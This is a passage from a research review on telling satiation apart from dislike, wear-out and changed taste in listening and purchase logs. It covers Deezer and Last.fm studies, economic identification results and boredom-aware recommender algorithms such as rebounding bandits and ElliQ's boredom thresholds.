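Growing gaps between listens are therefore compatible with two opposite effects of absence. In the example, a long absence makes the listener less likely to return to the song, as if they were forgetting it. Under satiation, a long absence makes them more likely to return, because the song's current value recovers. A service that responds to growing gaps by not playing the song for a while would help a satiated listener, but it would make a forgetful one more likely to abandon a song they still like.

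A better test is how the chance that a person returns to an item changes while they are away from it. In a copying model whose weights fall with distance, that chance falls with every other item the person consumes, whereas under satiation it should rise at first. Kapoor's entry rates are more direct evidence on this than growing gaps are, despite the problems with the simulated comparisons.

People may also abandon things for social reasons. *Before They Were Cool* (2026) uses 21.1 billion plays by Last.fm users to study whether early fans abandon artists who suddenly become popular. If some do, their declining plays could look like satiation with the music. The study also records whether people who discover an artist play that artist again three to twelve months later, which gives slow satiation time to fade.

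### How interest in new songs changes

Researchers at Deezer have logs that include skips as well as plays. In a 2022 study, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin found that interest in new songs rose and then fell. In their follow-up, *Ex2Vec* (2023), they looked at tracks released in August 2022 and sorted the histories of about 52,000 users into four groups by how many times the user was eventually exposed to the track. They counted a track as listened to if the user played more than 80% of it.

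All four groups listened to about 62% of tracks at the first exposure, so the first response gave little indication of who would become a regular listener. In the three groups with 17 or more exposures, interest then rose before falling, with a higher peak in groups with more exposures. In the group with 5 to 16 exposures, it only fell. Some of those users may have tired of the track quickly and others may never have liked it much, and the average curve can't separate them.

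In the three larger groups, the gaps between plays were fairly stable at first and then slowly grew. The same objection applies to this growth. The researchers wanted histories in which interest had ended, so they removed any that continued into the last fifth of the study period. Most of the remaining histories were probably for songs that the user had abandoned, and in such histories gaps can grow without satiation.

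The Ex2Vec model represents each user and song as a point in space. Every play temporarily moves the song closer to the user, and interest is highest at a middle distance. The model predicted whether a user would listen at a given exposure with a balanced accuracy of 64%, where guessing would score 50%. A simple rule predicting that the user will do the same as last time scored 60%. So knowing about exposure helps, but much of what makes someone skip a song on a particular occasion remains unexplained.

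The decline after many plays is better evidence of satiation than the growing gaps. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, analysed about 11 million interactions from Deezer and counted a play of under 30 seconds as a skip. The chance that a user listened rather than skipped peaked after about ten earlier plays and then fell. Users who lose interest early never reach high play counts, so those who do should be the keenest. Their interest fell anyway, so repetition probably lowered it. However, the curve doesn't show whether their interest came back after a rest, so the cause could be wear-out instead of satiation.

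The same study looked at the time since the last play. Users rarely skipped a song when they heard it again immediately, and there was another peak in listening after about 24 hours. The low skip rate seems to contradict the satiation equations, in which a song's value is lowest just after an exposure, but people who replay a song at once have often put it on a loop because they are especially keen on it that day. A service that immediately repeated a song of its own choosing could get a very different response. The peak at 24 hours probably reflects daily routines, which could raise a return rate without recovery from satiation.

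Recommenders commonly treat more plays as a sign of stronger preference. The researchers tried weighting each play by how likely people generally are to listen at that play count and after a gap that long. On the Deezer data, the share of held-out songs that appeared in a user's top ten recommendations rose from 2.39% to 2.47%, a small but statistically significant gain. Most users had played most songs only once, which leaves little repetition to learn from.

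### Why the studies disagree

Many repeats happen within minutes of each other, while satiation can take days or weeks to show. Suppose a listener plays a song five times in one evening, tires of it, leaves it for three weeks and then plays it five times in another evening. Of the nine gaps between plays, eight last minutes and one lasts three weeks. A model that predicts one play at a time does well on the eight short gaps if it always predicts a recently played song, but only the three-week gap shows satiation.

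Anderson and colleagues counted every event as a step, so short bursts of repetition strongly affect their results. Kapoor and colleagues counted each session as one step, and a session ended only after a six-hour break. This removed the bursts and made longer phases easier to see. Both findings can therefore be true of the same listener, who repeats a song for an evening but tires of it over a month.

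The share of listening that counts as repetition depends on the period over which repeats are counted. *RepeatNet* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports a repeat ratio of about 21% for artists within Last.fm sessions. Kapoor reports that about 77% of users' interactions on Last.fm were with familiar items, and *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) cites evidence that people stream familiar music more often than unfamiliar music. Both figures can hold if people often return to the same music but usually not in the same sitting.

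Anderson and colleagues also left out some satiation, because they predicted only which old item a person would choose when repeating something. This excludes cases where someone is tired of all their favourites and tries a new song. Benson and colleagues include the choice between old and new in their model, but as a separate step from the choice among old items.

Differences between people can also make satiation look like recency. Suppose half of all listeners have a 50% chance of returning to a song on any day, and the other half have a 5% chance. On the first day, 27.5% of listeners return. After five days, nearly all the frequent listeners have returned, so the daily return rate among those still away is only about 7%. The overall rate has fallen steeply although no individual's chance has changed. This fall could easily hide a slight rise in each listener's chance due to recovery during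 the absence.

In the 2022 Deezer study, Sguerra and colleagues found that users aged 21 or under began with less interest in new songs than older users, but their interest then rose more and fell faster. A curve averaged over all ages describes neither group well, and a service that used it to time repeats would probably bring songs back too early for some listeners and too late for others.

The same person can also repeat things at very different rates depending on the occasion. *Characterizing and Predicting Repeat Food Consumption Behavior for Just-in-Time Interventions* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.7 million food diary entries from 7,721 MyFitnessPal users. For the median user, about 50% of breakfast items were repeats from breakfasts in a seven-day window, compared with about 17% for dinner. People may tire of dinner foods faster, but they may also have less time to think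 about breakfast. A learner that explained all variety by satiation would conclude that the appeal of dinner foods takes much longer to recover. On average, about 11% of dinner items repeated something from a recent lunch, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often eat leftovers.

Finally, many logs leave out refusals. Anderson and colleagues' data consist of visits, clicks and views, so they don't show what people considered and turned down. Map data are also an imperfect record of visits, as Tomkins points out for a related dataset of requests for directions to restaurants. Not every search leads to a visit, and people may not look up a familiar place before they go, so a regular customer who has learned the way could look like someone who has lost interest.

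The Last.fm dataset that Sguerra and colleagues used in 2025 doesn't record how long people listened, so they inferred skips from the time until the next track. They found fewer skips than in their own data. Suppose two listeners play a song on Monday and again on Friday. In between, one skips it three times and the other never comes across it. A log of completed plays would be identical for both, although only the first listener passed up chances to hear the song.

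## What choices alone can reveal

Choices depend on how much a person likes each thing, how quickly they tire of it and how far ahead they plan. Different combinations of these can produce exactly the same choices, so even a complete log of offers and refusals may not be enough to tell them apart.

### Frequency and foresight

The simplest way to rank someone's tastes is to count what they choose. Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer (2024), in *A Taste for Variety*, analyse a person who repeatedly picks one of several actions and tires of the ones they pick often. Each action has a basic payoff u, which corresponds to base value. What it pays at a given moment is

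u × (1 − γ × f)

where f is the share of the person's past choices that went to the action, and γ, the fatigue factor, is above 0 and at most 1. Suppose γ is 1 and there are two actions, a worse one with u = 1 and a better one with u = 10.

A person who thinks only about the present picks whichever action pays more right now. Each time they pick the better action, its share rises and its payoff falls, so they keep switching until the two payoffs level out. If f is the better action's share, the worse action's share is 1 − f, and the payoffs are equal when

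10 × (1 − f) = 1 × f

which gives f = 10/11. The person picks the better action 10 times in 11, and both actions then pay about 0.91.

A person who plans ahead cares about the long-run average. The better action contributes f × 10 × (1 − f) to it and the worse one (1 − f) × 1 × f, which add up to 11 × f × (1 − f). This is largest when f is one half, so the planner picks each action equally often and averages 2.75, three times as much as the other person.

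Both people have the same tastes, but a fixed-value learner that applies the logit rule to their choices would estimate that one of them values the better action 2.3 units more (the natural logarithm of 10) and that the other is indifferent. The planner would still split choices equally if the better action paid 1,000, because the sum would still be a constant times f × (1 − f), which is largest when f is one half.

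With a weaker fatigue factor, the planner's choices do depend on the payoffs. For any fatigue factor γ, an action with share f contributes u × f × (1 − γ × f) to the average, and increasing f slightly adds to this at the rate u × (1 − 2 × γ × f). The planner balances these rates across actions, and so behaves like someone who thinks only about the present and tires twice as fast. With a fatigue factor of 0.5, the planner also picks the better action 10 times in 11.

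Someone can also tire of an action without ever switching. If γ is 0.6, the better action's payoff never falls below 4, so a person who thinks only about the present never tries the worse one. Someone with the same tastes who plans ahead would choose the worse action about 23% of the time.

A known end date changes the pattern again. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that over a long but finite period, a person can beat every steady mix if the best steady mix combines actions with different basic payoffs. With payoffs of 1 and 10 and γ = 1, taking the worse action for the first 37% of the time and the better one afterward yields an average of about 3.7. The first third of that person's log would contain only the worse action.

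In this model, old choices tire a person as much as recent ones. Das Sarma, Gollapudi and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice*, instead let boredom fade with time. Their boredom rule matches the satiation equations except for the units. In their example, water is always worth 1, while soda is worth 10 to someone who hasn't had it lately and loses up to 10 with constant drinking. If boredom builds and fades slowly, someone who thinks only about the present ends up drinking soda about 90% of the time. This keeps soda's value near 1, so they average about 1 per drink. Das Sarma and colleagues point out that alternating soda and water would yield about 3. The best share of soda is about 45%, so a good planner would drink soda less often than water despite liking it far more.

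The exact best sequence can be extremely hard to compute (the problem is NP-hard), but Das Sarma and colleagues prove that a simple rule comes close when boredom changes slowly. The person doubles the boredom of every item and then takes whatever looks best. As a result, two different people can produce the same log. Suppose boredom from constant soda lowers one drinker's enjoyment by at most 5, and she follows the doubling rule. It lowers another drinker's enjoyment by at most 10, and he thinks only about the present. Both make the same choices in the same order, with soda 90% of the time. The first drinker's enjoyment averages about 5 per drink, and she has no reason to change. The second drinker's averages about 1, and he would do much better with half as much soda. A service that cut back on soda would harm the first drinker and help the second, and it could not tell them apart from their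 past choices.

### Preferred but chosen no more often

How often people choose an option can mislead us about their preferences, even when they don't plan ahead. *Dynamic Choice and Repetition Aversion* models a person with stable preferences who dislikes choosing the same thing repeatedly. In this model, the person can prefer x to y, mind repeating x less than repeating y, and still choose x no more often than y.

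Competition from a third item can cause this. Suppose a listener always plays the best song that they aren't tired of. Their favourite is Z, which they want again after one other song. They like X more than Y, and they want X again after two other songs and Y again after three. The listener then plays Z, X, Z, Y and repeats that sequence. Whenever X is ready again, so is Z, so the listener plays Z first and X one turn later. X and Y each get a quarter of the plays, although the listener likes X more and recovers from it sooner.

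The order of choices can reveal more than the counts. The key condition in *Dynamic Choice and Repetition Aversion* is the Worse Follows Faster property. If a person prefers x to y and chooses y after x, before choosing x again, then the number of steps from x to y must be smaller than the shortest gap between any two choices of x. This holds for the listener above. If they play y a certain number of steps after x, even though they prefer x, they must still be tired of x, so they can't have been ready for x again after that many steps or fewer on any other occasion.

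A listener of this kind might play P, Q, R, Q, R, P, Q. They play Q second and fourth, so they are ready to hear it again after two steps. On the sixth play, two steps after the last Q, they choose P instead, so they prefer P to Q. Likewise, they play R third and fifth but choose Q on the seventh play, when they are ready for R again, so they prefer Q to R. If the pattern continues, the listener will play P, their favourite song, least often, at one play in five compared with two in five each for Q and R.

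But a perfectly regular cycle reveals nothing about preferences. If Z, X, Z, Y repeats forever, each song returns after its own fixed number of steps, and any song played in between must come sooner. The property therefore holds for every possible ranking of the three songs.

The inference also relies on all-or-nothing recovery, where the listener is either tired of a song or wants it as much as ever. It can fail if recovery is gradual, as in the satiation equations. Suppose the base values are 3 for Q, 2.6 for R and 2.5 for P. Let k be 4 for Q, 2 for R and 8 for P, and let g be 0.5 for all three. If the service opens with P and the listener then always takes the song with the highest current value, the record is again P, Q, R, Q, R, P, Q. The listener picks P at the sixth step because it has rested longer than Q and is worth 2.25, while Q is worth 1.75. The Worse Follows Faster property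 would rank P highest, but P has the lowest base value.

### Comparing the same thing after different histories

The axioms of Dolgopolov and colleagues separate base value from the effect of repetition, but they require richer evidence than a log of choices. Each comparison is between two items that may follow different histories. For example, someone might compare cake after a week of eating cake with a fruit tart after a month without tarts.

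Several of the axioms have a plain meaning. How much a person wants an item doesn't depend on which other items they had, only on how often they had this one. Having an item never makes the person want it more. And if cake after one history beats a tart after another history of the same length, it still does once the person has had one more cake in the first case and one more tart in the second. Together with the assumptions that only frequencies matter, and some more technical conditions, these imply that an item's current value is

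u × (1 − f)

which is the earlier formula with a fatigue factor of 1. The base values u are then unique except for their unit. If a person is indifferent between cake after a history in which half their desserts were cake and a tart after a history with no tarts, cake's base value is twice the tart's.

The axiom about one more cake and one more tart explains much of the formula's shape. After n desserts, m of them cake, the cake is worth u × (n − m) / n. One more cake reduces this to u × (n − m) / (n + 1), which is n / (n + 1) times its previous value. One more tart reduces the tart's value by the same factor, so the order of the two values stays the same.

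These are strong assumptions. The first rules out satiation spreading between similar drinks, as it does in McAlister's model, where drinking a Coke makes Dr. Pepper less attractive. The formula also implies that an item is worth nothing to someone who has had it every time, however high its base value, which seems wrong for staples such as bread and milk.

Dolgopolov and colleagues also show that their independence axioms don't fit a person who remembers only a fixed number of recent choices, such as the last ten. The axioms imply that repeating and reordering a history doesn't change the value of each dessert. An analyst could therefore repeat a history of cakes and tarts until it contained at least ten of each, then move either the cakes or the tarts to the end. The person would remember only cakes in one version and only tarts in the other, but both versions must give each dessert the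 same value as the original history did, so past choices can have no effect at all.

Even if the axioms were right, a log would not contain the comparisons needed to test them, because a person has only one history at each step. After five days of cake, they can choose between cake and a tart, but not between today's cake and the cake they would have had without those five days. If they switch to the tart, cake may have become less attractive or the tart more so. An analyst who assumes the formula and that the person thinks only about the present can still estimate base values from one long log, but the estimates are only as reliable as those assumptions. In the example with payoffs of 1 and 10, the ratio of choices exactly equals the ratio of payoffs.

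### Past choices and lasting tastes

Combining many people's logs provides more histories to compare, but the people may also differ in their tastes. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, describes the general problem that people who have done something before are often more likely to do it again. The experience may have changed them, which Heckman calls true state dependence, or they may have been more inclined to do it all along, which makes the dependence spurious.

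Heckman illustrates this with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means the event happens. If people have different urns whose contents never change, past draws predict future ones without affecting them. If everyone starts with the same urn but each red draw adds more red balls, past draws do affect future ones. The contents may also change at random over time, regardless of what the person draws. In these terms, dislike means the urn has few red balls, and changed taste means some of its contents have been randomly replaced. Satiation means each red draw removes red balls that return later.

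Differences between people can make satiation look like recency in consumption logs. They can also reverse the apparent effect of a past play. Suppose half of all listeners play a song 80% of the time after skipping it and 60% of the time after playing it. The other half play it 20% of the time after skipping it and 10% after playing it. Everyone is less likely to play the song if they played it last time. But in the combined data, listeners play the song 49% of the time after a play and only 37% after a skip, because most of the earlier plays came from listeners who like the song. An analyst looking only at the combined data would wrongly conclude that playing the song makes people want it more.

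The remedy is to give each person their own baseline and look at how their choices vary around it. Heckman applied a version of this to married women's employment. He found that past work still affected current work for women beyond their childbearing years, but that methods that controlled poorly for personal differences greatly overstated the effect. The unobserved differences also drifted over time, so a constant baseline for each person would not have fully captured them.

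In *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026) found that ignoring households' lasting tastes greatly overstates the effect of the previous purchase on soft-drink choices too. They used 47,933 purchases by 8,100 US households in 2019, sorted into categories such as cola and citrus. Households bought the same category as last time in 59% of cases. Without lasting household tastes in the model, the estimated effect of the previous purchase was between 1.5 and 2.5 on the logit scale, even with controls for income, household size and race. When they allowed each household its own tastes, the effect fell to between 0.02 and 0.29. The estimated effect of price hardly changed.

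Their method relies on the order of purchases. Take households that bought cola first and citrus fourth, with one of each in between. The sequence was either cola, cola, citrus, citrus or cola, citrus, cola, citrus. A household's lasting taste for cola affects both sequences equally, because they contain the same drinks. But one has two repeats and the other has none. At constant prices, the logit rule implies that the sequence with repeats is more common by a factor of

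exp(effect of a past cola on cola + effect of a past citrus drink on citrus)

This factor is about 21 in the estimates that ignore household tastes and about 1.2 in the new estimates. If satiation were the main effect of past purchases, the factor would be below 1. Both this comparison and the more general method that Dano and colleagues developed for changing prices require at least four purchases per household.

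Earlier studies of brand choice also allowed for lasting tastes, but *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) notes that they used random-effects models, which require an assumption about how tastes vary across households. Dano and colleagues' method doesn't need that assumption, but it does assume that each household's tastes stay constant. If something else made a household prefer cola for a while, each cola purchase could still appear to have led to the next.

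A small positive effect doesn't rule out people getting tired of cola, because the estimate combines habit with satiation, and the two may largely cancel out. A household can also contain several drinkers. Each step in the model is a purchase, so the model leaves out the decision to buy nothing, which is what someone tired of all soft drinks would do. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) includes that option and separately tracks the last brand bought and the time since the last purchase, both of which an analyst needs to study satiation.

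### Assumptions about the chooser

Suppose an analyst has enough data on one listener to know exactly how likely they are to play a song at every level of satiation. Rawat and Rust explain why these probabilities don't determine the listener's values, even if the analyst knows how the listener weighs the future and how satiation changes. With ten levels of satiation and a choice between the song and silence, the analyst has to find twenty values from ten probabilities. Setting the value of silence to zero at every level would leave only ten values to find, but silence may be more welcome than usual after three hours of music. The analyst would then misread a growing wish for quiet as satiation with the song.

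Rawat and Rust also show how to fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. Suppose a listener is saving a favourite song for a party and plays it only 10% of the time when it comes up before then. This method gives playing the song a reward of −2.3 and skipping it −0.1, which reproduces the 10%. If the host cancels the party, the listener has no reason to save the song and plays it. A learner with these rewards still predicts 10%, because it has treated the listener's plan to save the song as a preference for skipping it.

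A change of circumstances can therefore provide information that more data of the same kind can't. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that rewards become identifiable, up to a constant, if an analyst observes the same person in two environments that differ enough in how actions lead to later states. For example, if the two soda drinkers with identical logs learn that today is their last chance to have soda, the planner no longer has a reason to save it for later. Soda is worth 5.5 to the planner at that point and water is worth 1, so the planner takes the soda. The drinker who thinks only about the present remains close to indifferent.

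This test works because the analyst considers only two kinds of chooser, both of which try to get what they value. Without such a restriction, no amount of behaviour is enough to identify the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns rewards into actions, including any biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some planner, because a planner can ignore the rewards and simply produce the behaviour.

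A listener who plays a song five times and then skips it may like the song but be tired of it. They may also have no preferences and act by reflex, or value nothing except doing exactly what they did. They may even hate the song and always do the opposite of what would please them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity. An account in which the listener has no preferences, or values only their own exact behaviour, is among the simplest because it needs little more than a description of that behaviour. A realistic account of tastes and biases is more complex. Reversing both the tastes and the planner in the realistic account adds only two minus signs, so the reversed account is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result to show that an agent that picks a reward function compatible with the behaviour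 and maximises it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

People sometimes act against their own wishes, though a music service needn't plan for listeners who always do. In the experiments on variety, many students who chose snacks in advance later wanted less variety, and some listeners switched to songs they enjoyed less. A learner that assumes people always choose what they will enjoy most would infer the wrong preferences for both groups.

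The theorem applies when analysts know only how people behave, and they usually know more than that. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions about how others choose. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that current methods work well on many well-specified problems. The experiments with ratings justify some assumptions about satiation, such as that enjoyment often falls with repetition and partly returns with rest. But these assumptions come from outside the log and rely on people reporting their enjoyment accurately.

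### What each cause predicts

If an analyst assumes that people mostly choose what they currently want, the possible reasons for turning something down lead to different predictions.

| Cause | After a gap without the item | At first exposure | Similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | The person wants it again, more so after a longer gap | They accept it if its base value is high | They want these less too, then recover |
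| Dislike | They still turn it down | They turn it down, or try it once and then stop | They often turn these down too |
| Wear-out | They still turn it down | They accept it | They may tire of these, without recovering |
| Changed taste | They still turn it down, unless their taste changes back | They accept it if this was before the change | They lose interest even in ones they rarely had |
| Stock at home | They buy it again once the stock runs out | They buy it | They buy fewer substitutes until then |
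| Curiosity about something else | They return once they have tried the new thing | They accept it, perhaps out of curiosity | They turn to unfamiliar items, similar or not |

Satiation and dislike are the easiest pair to separate, provided there is a long enough gap between plays. After a rest, for example, the listener kept song A 86% of the time but song D only 27%. However, if a listener plays a song only when they feel like it, every gap in the log ends at a moment when they want the song, so they will always seem to have recovered. A gap the listener didn't choose is better evidence, such as when the service loses the rights to a song for a month and then automatically plays it again. Growing gaps between plays are weak evidence of satiation, because the listener chooses them and because they also occur in models without boredom.

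Slow satiation can't be told apart from wear-out in a log that is short compared with the recovery time. A gap between choices of the same item only puts an upper limit on how fast its value might recover. For example, if a month without a song restores less than a tenth of the value it had lost, that rules out satiation with a half-life under about six and a half months, but not slower satiation.

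Wear-out and dislike look the same if the log leaves out the early exposures. Even with a complete log, it is hard to tell wear-out from a change in taste. Suppose a listener plays one folk album every day in spring and refuses it in autumn. If they still enjoy other folk albums they rarely played, wear-out is more likely. If they have lost interest in those too, their taste may have changed, or they may have tired of the whole style through repetition.

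Purchase records alone can't show whether someone has stopped buying a product because they are satiated or because they still have some at home. One person buys twelve cans of cola and drinks one a day. Another drinks all twelve in a weekend and doesn't want cola for the next ten days. Both buy again after twelve days, and both would probably wait longer after buying 24 cans. A record of when they drank each can would distinguish the two cases. The problem hardly arises in music streaming, where playing a song doesn't use up a supply.

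Satiation and curiosity can both make a listener switch songs, but they lead to different choices when no new songs are available. A listener who is tired of a song will switch to a familiar one, while a listener who was only curious will stay. This situation may never occur in a large catalogue that adds new songs every day.

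## Recommender systems that model boredom

A recommender decides what people see next, so it can create informative gaps between exposures that a log of past choices may lack. For example, it can hold a song back for a month and then play it to find out whether the listener wants it again. Researchers have built several systems that try to avoid boring people. A few estimate how much someone values an item after a break from it, while others only predict the next response better or keep people in the app longer.

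Most of these systems start from the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the one it picked. For a music service, the arms are songs and the reward is the listener's enjoyment. In the standard problem, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so the ideal policy is to play the arm with the highest average reward every time.

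### Rebounding bandits

Leqi and colleagues replace the fixed distributions with the satiation equations, so each song has its own base value b, retained share of satiation g, and loss per unit of satiation k. The ideal policy is then a schedule of songs instead of the single best song played repeatedly.

If all the songs have the same b, g and k, the best schedule is a rotation. Each play of a song lowers the value of every later play of that song by k × gⁿ, where n is the number of steps between the two plays. This loss shrinks as n grows, so the service should space out the plays of each song as widely as it can. Suppose three songs all have b = 3, k = 3 and g = 0.5. Rotating them gives an average value of 2.57 per play in the long run. Playing each song twice before moving to the next gives 2.14, and playing only one song gives close to 0.

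A greedy policy, which always plays the song with the highest current value, produces this rotation without planning ahead, because the song that has gone unplayed the longest has the highest value. Leqi and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal for identical songs over any number of steps if satiation has no random component.

When songs differ, the greedy policy can fail because it replays a song before the song has recovered enough. Suppose a service has four steps to fill. Song X is worth 1 on its first play, while song Y has b = 1.875, k = 1 and g = 0.5. The greedy policy plays Y three times, for 1.875, 1.375 and 1.125, and then X for 1, for a total of 5.375. Playing X third and Y fourth lowers the reward at the third step by 0.125, but the rest raises Y's last play to 1.5, so the total becomes 5.75.

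How much reward a greedy policy loses depends on how fast people recover from boredom. With songs A and B from the earlier examples, the greedy policy ends up alternating between them and averages a reward of 1.50 per step, while playing A every third step averages only slightly more, 1.52. In Das Sarma and colleagues' example of soda and water, where boredom fades slowly, a greedy drinker averages about 1 per drink when 3 is possible.

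Finding the exact best schedule can take a long time. For five songs and 30 steps, Leqi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds with a commercial solver. Planning 1 to 15 steps at a time took no more than 2 seconds and earned a similar total reward.

A real service also has to learn b, g and k. Explore-Estimate-Plan, the algorithm that Leqi and colleagues propose, begins by playing each song many times in a row. This takes about T^(2/3) of the T available steps, so with 1,000 steps and five songs, the listener hears each song about 20 times.

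The algorithm then estimates each song's parameters from these runs. Without random shocks, the first four plays of song A are worth 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The algorithm takes the first value, 3, as the base value and calculates how far each play falls below it, which gives 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Under the satiation equations, each drop after the first equals g times the previous drop, plus g × k. A straight line fitted to each drop against the previous one has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1.5, so g is 0.5 and k is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, the correct values. Random shocks make the estimates less exact, but the errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of plays. The algorithm then uses the estimates to plan the remaining steps, a few at a time.

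Explore-Estimate-Plan therefore recovers base value for a listener who fits the equations. It can also tell satiation from dislike, because song A's value starts at 3 and falls, while the disliked song D is worth 0 from the first play.

But the method relies on the listener being rested at the first play. Suppose the listener has been hearing song A on the radio and starts with a satiation of 0.5. The plays are then worth 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.19. The algorithm can fit these values perfectly with b = 1.5, k = 1.5 and g = 0.5, so its estimate of the base value is half the true value, and the exploration data don't show the mistake. A long rest would reveal it, because the song would then be worth 3, twice its estimated maximum, but the algorithm stops updating its estimates when exploration ends.

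The method also needs a numerical measure of enjoyment after every play, which a record of skips doesn't provide. Leqi and colleagues tested it only on simulated listeners who satiate exactly as the equations describe.

In rebounding bandits, playing one song does not affect the rewards of the others, although Leqi and colleagues note that a diner who is sick of one pizzeria would probably avoid another too. In *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), every choice changes a hidden state that affects the rewards of all options. The influence of old choices fades quickly, so the algorithm ignores choices older than a set number of steps. It treats a block of choices as a single arm, picks the block with the highest plausible reward and updates its estimates after each block.

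Because this algorithm collects rewards while it learns, its regret grows roughly with √T. An earlier method for the same problem, which explored first and then committed to a plan, had regret of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 steps, the two rates give 100 and 464, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the expected reward in this model consists entirely of interactions between the current choice and earlier ones, so a designer who wanted to recover base values would have to add a term for what an item is worth by itself.

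### Recent frequency

Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018), in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, recommend film genres and make a genre's value depend on how often it appeared among the last w recommendations. The most recent recommendation counts as 1, the one before it as 1/2, the next as 1/3 and so on. A genre's recency ρ is the sum of these weights over the positions where it appears. With w = 10, comedy has a recency of 1.33 if the latest film and the third-latest were comedies, and 2.93 if all ten were. The genre's value is then a polynomial in ρ:

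v = θ₀ + θ₁ × ρ + θ₂ × ρ² + …

The constant θ₀ is the genre's value when none of the last w films belonged to it, so it corresponds to base value. Unlike the satiation equations, this formula can also represent tastes that grow with familiarity, because it is a polynomial and can rise before it falls.

Warlop and colleagues fitted the formula to ratings from the film website MovieLens. Average ratings of comedies, action films and thrillers fell as recency rose. For dramas, ratings rose at first and then fell, so a straight line explained none of the variation, while a quadratic explained 77%. These figures probably refer to average ratings at each level of recency, which are much easier to predict than one person's rating of one film.

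MovieLens records when people submit a rating, which may be long after they watched the film, as Warlop and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who joins the site might rate forty films from memory in one evening. If their favourite comedies come to mind first, the later comedies will get lower ratings even if the person isn't bored with comedy.

Their learning algorithm estimates each genre's polynomial from the ratings so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty and plans ahead. Its regret grows roughly with √T, and the bound does not depend on the number of possible histories, which is nearly ten million for five genres and ten films. The √T rate is better than Explore-Estimate-Plan's, but the algorithm has less to learn because it assumes how quickly each film's effect fades, which Explore-Estimate-Plan has to estimate.

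Under this assumption, θ₀ measures base value only if people recover fully from satiation within w recommendations. If someone needs 50 films to recover from a run of thrillers and w is 10, the remaining satiation lowers the estimate of θ₀, and the system records it as weaker liking for thrillers. Recency also counts recommendations rather than time, so a viewer who returns from a month's holiday has the same recency as on the day they left.

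### Fatigue within a list

Click models describe how people move down a list of recommendations. In the version that Cao, Sun and colleagues (2020) develop in *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models*, the chance that a user clicks an item they have reached is

relevance × f(h)

where h is the number of items of the same type that appeared earlier in the list. The discount f(h) is 1 for the first item of a type and falls after that. After each item the user may leave, and they are at least as likely to stay after a click as after passing over an item.

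The best order is easy to find by always showing the video with the highest current value next. Suppose two dance videos have relevance 0.50 and 0.45, a cooking video has 0.40, and f(1) is 0.8. After the first dance video, the second is worth 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the service should show the first dance video, then the cooking video, then the second dance video. The model has no recovery, so holding back a dance video can't make it more attractive later in the list. This greedy order is therefore optimal even though the items differ.

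To learn relevance and the discount together, the algorithm estimates an item's relevance only from occasions when it was the first of its type in a list. It then estimates the discount by comparing the clicks on later items with their estimated relevance. If an item has too few observations, the algorithm puts it at the top of the next user's list. In simulations with 10,000 users, average regret was about four times as high when the algorithm had to learn the discount as when it was given the discount from the start.

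Cao and colleagues also ran a test using eight days of logs, with 26 million ad records, from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. They used the logs to estimate how often people click on 100 products and how often they continue browsing. But they chose the discount for repetition themselves, at about 10% for each further item of the same type, so the test gives no evidence that Taobao's customers tire of similar products.

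Estimating relevance from first showings is a sensible way to keep fatigue out of the estimate, but it works only within one list. The algorithm treats a user who saw twenty dance videos yesterday as fresh today. It also pools data from many users, so it estimates an item's average appeal at the start of a list. We can't tell from that average whether a particular person who ignores the item is tired of it or dislikes it.

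### Boredom thresholds

*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) estimates two numbers for each person and item. The threshold t is the gap the person needs between offers of the item, and q is the chance that they accept it once that gap has passed. Before then, they always refuse. A person who loves drawing but wants it only twice a week has a high t and a high q, while a person who dislikes drawing has a low q.

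The work grew out of ElliQ, a home robot for older people that suggests about 150 activities, such as games and health check-ins. If the person accepts a suggestion, the robot can make another, but a refusal ends the session. With so few activities, the robot has to repeat some.

The algorithm first searches for t. For example, it might offer drawing after a gap of seven sessions. In the simpler of two versions, it makes five offers at that gap before changing it. If the person refuses all five, it treats the gap as too short and tries a longer one. If they accept at least one, it tries a shorter one. Once it has narrowed t down, it enforces the gap and uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to learn q.

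This procedure can mistake weak liking for boredom. A rested person who accepts an activity 10% of the time has a 59% chance of refusing it five times in a row, after which the algorithm will look for a longer gap. The chance is only 3% for someone who accepts it half the time. Zvi and Kaminka's simulator has the same problem. If a real user had always refused an activity, they gave the simulated user the maximum threshold of 14 sessions, although dislike would produce constant refusal. The robot would then rarely offer the activity, which is a reasonable response to dislike, but it would be treating the dislike as boredom.

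In a trial with 34 ElliQ users, the acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for the company's existing rules. But the system in this trial combined a bandit algorithm with minimum gaps that the company had set for everyone, and didn't learn any thresholds. The company's existing system also enforced such gaps, so the trial doesn't show how much the gaps contributed.

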